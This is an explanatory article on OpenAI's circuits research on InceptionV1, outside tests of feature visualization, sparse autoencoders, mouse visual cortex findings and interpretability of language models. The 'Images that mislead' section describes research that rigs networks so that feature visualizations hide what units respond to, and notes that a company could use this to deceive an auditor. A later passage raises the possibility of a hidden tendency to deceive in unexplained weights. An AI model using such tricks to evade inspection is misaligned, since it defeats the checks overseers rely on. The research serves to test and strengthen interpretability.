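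Schubert wrote the code that produced the detectors' tuning curves and the code for NMF, both on InceptionV1 and the other networks, and designed the figures that present these results. Chelsea Voss wrote the code that tested the two groups on artificial images and designed the figures about later neurons. Schubert and Voss wrote the text, with feedback from Olah.

### Building curve detectors by hand

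The team's most demanding test of its understanding was its study of curve detectors. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in mixed3b that each respond to curves at a particular angle. They had expected the work to take a week, but it took months.

Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by eye into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images with no curve, without seeing how strongly each had activated one of the neurons, 3b:379. The images that strongly activated the neuron were reliably curves. Weak activations were harder to explain, although some of those images turned out to contain faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's activity when images were weighted by activation strength. The authors attributed the rest to labeling errors and misfires on noisy images, but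 this figure alone doesn't rule out a weaker second function.

Artificial images allowed more control, and simple drawings of curves raised a neuron's activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. The neurons' tuning curves overlapped, so as an image rotated, one neuron stopped firing and the next one started. There were gaps between some angles, which *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) helped to fill using sparse autoencoders. A barely visible change in a curve could alter a neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

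To explain how the neurons produce the behavior seen in these experiments, the team traced the weights from earlier layers. At each point along its preferred curve, a curve detector receives positive weights from earlier detectors of small curves at a similar angle. Earlier detectors of curves facing the opposite way inhibit it.

If this account is right, a person should be able to build a curve detector from it without training a network. Olah did so, and Cammarata extended the work. A short Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, building up from simple edges to curves. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues, 2021) compared how the handmade and trained neurons responded to the same artificial curves. The handmade neurons responded roughly as the trained ones did across a range of curve sizes and angles, but they handled changes in color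 and texture less well.

The test shows that the algorithm the team described is enough to detect drawn curves, but not that the trained neurons do nothing else. Olah and colleagues acknowledged many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. Schubert built the system that distributed many of the experiments in both curve articles across multiple computers, and helped with the transparent images that *Curve Detectors* uses to show attribution.

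### Larger patterns and other networks

Other articles in the series looked beyond single circuits. One covered equivariance, the group's term for families of transformed copies of a feature. For this work, the researchers trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. As they had predicted, it developed families of curve and boundary detectors like those InceptionV1 had learned without this constraint. The new network classified images very poorly because they had made no effort to tune it.

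Two articles from April 2021 describe patterns on the scale of a whole layer. *Branch Specialization* (Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes how related neurons gather in one of a layer's parallel branches. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss, Schubert and colleagues, 2021) describes stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer, which appear in networks that average each channel over all positions after that layer. Petrov and colleagues suspected that the stripes preserve information about vertical position that the averaging would otherwise destroy. When they retrained three common networks without the averaging step, the stripes disappeared from InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not from VGG19.

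The team also applied its methods to CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns from images paired with text. Goh, Olah and colleagues published this work in Distill as *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), outside the circuits series. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, most neurons in the version the team studied were easy to interpret, but the team could not find a neuron for San Francisco, even though CLIP often recognized photographs taken there.

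Schubert's credited contributions to these projects ranged from general infrastructure to the chance discovery of weight banding. The table includes the survey of early vision, *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*.

| Article | One finding | Schubert's credited part |
|---|---|---|
| *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* | Many of the network's first 1,056 neurons fall into families that detect similar features. | Infrastructure, with Petrov and others |
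| *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* | Many neurons are rotated, resized, recolored or mirrored copies of one feature. | A fairly detailed study of this symmetry in high-low frequency detectors, with Voss |
| *Visualizing Weights* | A few groups of channels can summarize the weights of a whole family of neurons. | The experiments behind the high-low frequency example and its NMF groups |
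| *Weight Banding* | Training on images turned by 90 degrees makes the horizontal stripes vertical. | Discovered the stripes by accident and took them for a bug |
| *Branch Specialization* | All 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in one branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. | An early version of Microscope, which made the discovery possible |
| *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* | One CLIP neuron responds to Spider-Man in costume or in a drawing, to a spider, and to the written word "spider". | Help with general infrastructure |

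## How other researchers tested and extended the work, 2020–2026

The Clarity team tested its explanations mainly on a few groups of neurons it had studied for a long time. This left open whether feature visualizations help other people understand a network, and whether the approach works on other neurons and networks. Researchers outside OpenAI began to measure this in 2020.

### Predicting a neuron's response

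If an image shows what a neuron detects, people who see it should be able to predict which photographs will activate that neuron. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1, a convolutional neural network (CNN), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed each participant nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very little. The participant then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel more, so random guessing would be right half the time.

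Participants who saw optimized images, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, chose correctly 82% of the time. Those who saw dataset examples were right 92% of the time, felt more confident, and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds sooner on average. Only ten people took part, but a second experiment with 23 gave the same ranking, with 72% for optimized images and 91% for dataset examples. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference.

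The comparison may favor photographs, because the two images people chose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that explanations are meant to show how a network handles natural images. They also made the task as easy as they could by pairing photographs from opposite extremes of a channel's activation, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

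The main argument for optimized images is that they separate causes from correlations, which this experiment did not test. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test it in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to boats should pick the copy in which the boat is visible.

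Without any reference images, online participants were right 60% of the time. Optimized images raised this to about 67%, but photographs from the dataset worked equally well. Mixing five photographs with four optimized images gave no clear advantage either. Optimized images therefore gave people some causal information, but no more than photographs did.

Both experiments used InceptionV1. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first task with nine networks and 767 units, collecting more than 130,000 responses. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights and biases, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. People scored about 80% on every network when shown dataset examples, which helped more than optimized images in each case.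 No network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs were slightly harder.

For two of the networks, the researchers then made the task harder by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Performance fell almost to chance with optimized images and also dropped sharply with photographs. People had learned to recognize the images that activated a unit most strongly but understood little about how it responded to others.

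Earlier researchers had tuned the visualization method for InceptionV1, which may have put other networks at a disadvantage. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of optimization steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but could not revisit every setting. They also tested only single units, so they could not detect features spread over several units.

Olah and colleagues had pointed out that user studies measure whether an explanation is useful, not whether it is true. A neuron can detect curves even if a newcomer can't work that out from nine pictures. This point is a stronger defense of the Clarity team's detailed studies of neurons than of feature visualization as a way to explain a neuron to someone else.

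### Images that mislead

An optimized image could also be misleading about a neuron. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which these images are unrelated to how a neuron responds to photographs. They added a small classifier that detects when someone is running feature visualization, which is possible because the process starts from noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph.

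Suppose InceptionV1 has one unit, F, that responds to feathers and another, D, that responds to donuts. The added classifier E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for noise or an optimized image. In simplified form, the researchers then add three units, where k is a large number:

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, which makes B zero and C equal to F, so A responds to feathers. During feature visualization, E is 0, which makes C zero and A equal to D. The optimization produces a picture of a donut, even though A ignores donuts in photographs. When the researchers altered every unit in the last layer this way, InceptionV1's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different technique, they made the feature visualizations of all 512 units in a layer of another network, ResNet-50, nearly identical without changing its accuracy.

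A company could use such tricks to hide something from an auditor who relies on feature visualization. But the tricks are not evidence that ordinary training produces misleading images, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. In each layer, they compared the activations caused by an optimized image for a class, such as "cat", with those caused by photographs of the same class. They scored the similarity on a scale where 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 for about the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

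Researchers concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. The result is strong evidence that the network processes visualizations of classes differently from photographs, even in layers that detect parts of objects. However, the test covered only visualizations for the last layer, while most of the circuits research relied on visualizations for neurons in earlier layers.

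Geirhos and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument that feature visualization, which looks for the inputs where a function is largest or smallest, reveals little about the function elsewhere. If a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 10, a person who knows only the two extreme images can guess 5 for every other image and never be wrong by more than 5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no other way of using the two extremes guarantees a smaller error. The proof concerns the worst case, so the images may still be informative about many real neurons.

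Geirhos and colleagues advised using feature visualization to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods. The Clarity team had largely worked this way. *Feature Visualization* recommended checking images against dataset examples, and *Zoom In* listed seven kinds of evidence that curve detectors detect curves, only one of which was feature visualization. Geirhos and colleagues cautioned that combining methods can still fail, because other researchers had found ways to manipulate dataset examples too.

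### Better images

Part of the problem is that maximizing activation rewards exaggeration. The optimization can fill an image with copies of a pattern, or add strange details, if this makes the neuron fire more. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, replaced the objective. Their program looks for an image whose activations resemble those of real photographs:

1. It collects reference images, either photographs of a class or crops of photographs that strongly activate the chosen neuron.
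2. It records the activations of each channel in several layers and sorts them from lowest to highest.
3. It does the same for the image it is making, then changes the image so that the two sorted lists match.

If a channel has activations of 0, 2 and 4 at three positions in the reference, an image with activations of 9, 8 and 9 is a poor match. Matching the reference therefore discourages repetition. Sorting the activations discards their positions, so the program does not simply copy a photograph.

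Using real photographs as references can again introduce features that are only correlated with what a neuron detects. If many of the references for a neuron that detects birds' beaks have grass in the background, matching their activations would add grass to the image. To reduce this, VITAL weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the chosen neuron.

Görgün and colleagues made images for ImageNet classes with VITAL and other methods, then used CLIP, a separate network, to classify them. For ResNet-50, CLIP correctly classified 67% of VITAL's images and 69% of real photographs. It correctly classified only 7% of images made with the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization*, and 13% of those made with MACO, a 2023 refinement that fixes the strength of each wave and adjusts only its position. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images received higher ratings than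 the other synthetic images, and people described them more accurately. The main study did not compare VITAL's images with dataset examples, so it does not show whether VITAL closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

### Objections to circuits

Critics had reason to suspect that the circuits researchers had picked unusually clear examples. Borowski and colleagues tested this for the feature visualization images. People did slightly better on channels that *Feature Visualization* had presented as easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. This offers some reassurance about the choice of neurons but little about circuits, because participants did not trace weights, and curve detectors may have unusually tidy ones.

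The amount of work is another obstacle. The Clarity team spent months on ten curve detectors, and InceptionV1 is tiny by current standards. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing each of the roughly 7,000 units they counted in InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 human responses and cost about $25,000. These tests would measure only how well people can predict the units' responses. The researchers released their data so that others could develop automatic measures.

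If researchers understand 95% of a network's weights, the other 5% could still contain the part that matters most for safety, such as a tendency to deceive people. One way to check for such gaps is to rebuild the network from only the part they understand and measure how much worse it performs. A large drop in performance would show that the explanation is missing something, but a small drop is less conclusive because the missing part might matter only in rare situations.

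Olah and colleagues themselves called polysemantic neurons "a major challenge for the circuits agenda". They hoped that researchers could either "unfold" a network into neurons with one meaning each or train networks without polysemantic neurons. Sparse autoencoders later offered a way to unfold networks.

### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curve detectors

A sparse autoencoder finds features in combinations of neurons. Suppose left-facing curves activate neurons 1 and 2, and right-facing curves activate neurons 1 and 3. Neuron 1 is ambiguous by itself, but the two curves can be distinguished because the autoencoder can learn a separate feature for each combination.

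It does this by approximating a layer's activations, x, as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is that feature's strength in the current image. There are usually several times more features than neurons. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately and penalizes the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at once.

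In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton applied this method to the model's first five layers and tested the resulting features on the same kind of artificial curves the Clarity team had used. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, while others responded to angles for which no single neuron existed. Gorton describes the circuits series as the original project of mechanistic interpretability, now the usual name for research that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks.

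The method also separated some polysemantic neurons. Neuron 359 of mixed3b responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into one feature for each angle and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an error by the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. As the penalty increased, the mixed feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger, which supports this explanation. In the second layer, the autoencoder also produced a feature that clearly detects brightness gradients. The Clarity team had not been able to classify that feature's main neuron.

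These results support the idea of superposition, because they revealed clear features that single neurons did not show. Gorton called the paper "a very early report". She presented examples instead of a systematic survey and did not trace the circuits that connect the new features.

To save computing power, Gorton had trained the autoencoders for mixed3a and mixed3b on only one of each layer's parallel branches, assuming that each feature would stay within a branch. Later experiments on all branches of mixed3b showed that many features are spread across them. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, with up to about 80% of a feature in one branch. This agrees with the Clarity team's finding that curve neurons cluster in one branch, but also shows that looking at single neurons had made the separation seem cleaner than it is. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using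 k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work and concluded that understanding the whole network would require automated interpretation.

Sparse autoencoders can also improve feature visualization. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, adapted feature visualization to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a network that generates images by removing noise in many steps. Optimizing for a single channel often produced a jumble of things such as eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Optimizing for an autoencoder's features gave clearer pictures, including human figures and roses. One feature responded to diagonal compositions, which was hard to see from its dataset examples because they showed unrelated objects.

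The optimization produced only noise unless it started from an image that the model had generated with the chosen feature amplified. These starting images were often nearly uniform, so the recognizable figures probably did not come from them. The researchers judged the results by eye and did not test whether the pictures help people predict anything.

### High-low frequency detectors and the mouse brain

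*Zoom In* argued that if researchers found a feature in an artificial network and biologists then discovered it in a brain, this would be "extremely strong evidence" for the universality hypothesis. Some neuroscientists had told the team that high-low frequency detectors were a candidate for such a feature.

Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, reported similar neurons in mice. They studied the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Their method closely resembles feature visualization:

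1. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording the activity of thousands of neurons.
2. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image.
3. They used this model to make an image that should excite a neuron as much as possible, and 20 others that should differ from one another but still produce at least 85% of that response.
4. The next day, they showed the images to the same mice.

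Across 500 neurons, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the most exciting image. This was somewhat below the model's prediction but much higher than the response to control images, so the varied images reflected what the living neurons respond to.

Many of the neurons divided their field of view into two parts. One part preferred a fixed pattern, and the other preferred a texture, even when its position shifted. In about 77% of neurons, the texture had a higher frequency than the fixed pattern. The researchers then gave the model images of bird outlines filled with stripes, in which the bird and the background could differ in frequency, angle or both. Almost all the model neurons preferred images with a boundary. The two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in frequency for 39% of the neurons, only in angle for 22%, and in both for 38%.

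Ding and colleagues cited Schubert's article and wrote that these neurons closely parallel high-low frequency detectors. Andreas Tolias, one of the study's senior authors, said in a University of Göttingen press release that differences in texture or frequency are the kinds of signals needed to separate an object from its background. Schubert and colleagues had inferred the same use for high-low frequency detectors from InceptionV1's weights.

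The mouse neurons match InceptionV1's detectors only partly. The two groups of neurons that feed the detectors respond to fine or smooth areas in general, while the mouse neurons are more selective. Swapping a mouse neuron's preferred texture for one preferred by another neuron reduced the response to 74%, and replacing the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs reduced it to 55%. The preference for frequency boundaries comes from tests on the model of the mouse neurons, not on live mice.

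Universality is a claim about circuits as well as features. Ding and colleagues examined a separate map of connections between mouse neurons and found that neurons tend to tolerate more variation than the neurons that feed into them, but they did not look for the two opposing groups that build high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1. They were searching for any kind of variation that neurons tolerate, rather than testing the prediction, and the resemblance emerged from the results. The study is better evidence for universality than a comparison of artificial networks alone, but it does not show that the similar feature is built by the same circuit.

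The same kind of optimization also works with models of the human brain. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) made images to excite chosen regions of the visual cortex and tested them on people in a brain scanner.

### From image classifiers to language models

Olah continued the circuits research at Anthropic, where the team applied it to language models in the Transformer Circuits series. Carter contributed to some of the series' main papers, but Schubert was not an author of any of them. The first, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), also aimed to read algorithms from weights. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, move information between words with components called attention heads, so the researchers began with circuits of heads instead of neurons.

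*Zoom In* had proposed that networks store several features in the same neurons to save neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Anthropic researchers tested this explanation by training very small networks on artificial data with more features than neurons. When the features rarely occurred together, the networks stored several in the same neurons, as this explanation predicts. In 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* used a sparse autoencoder to extract interpretable features from a small language model. Features, circuits and superposition were still central by then, but researchers no longer treated the single neuron as the usual unit of analysis.

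Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced circuits of such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers found features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento. *Zoom In* had called for this kind of test. The researchers reported their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

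In 2025, OpenAI researchers took a different approach, closer to the other solution that *Zoom In* had suggested for polysemantic neurons. They trained small language models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark in code, became small enough to understand. Many of their neurons had a clear meaning, which made the neuron a useful unit of analysis again in these models.

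Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, a group that included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, assessed the whole field in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They saw recent progress but concluded that the methods still need conceptual and practical improvements before many of the hoped-for benefits can follow.
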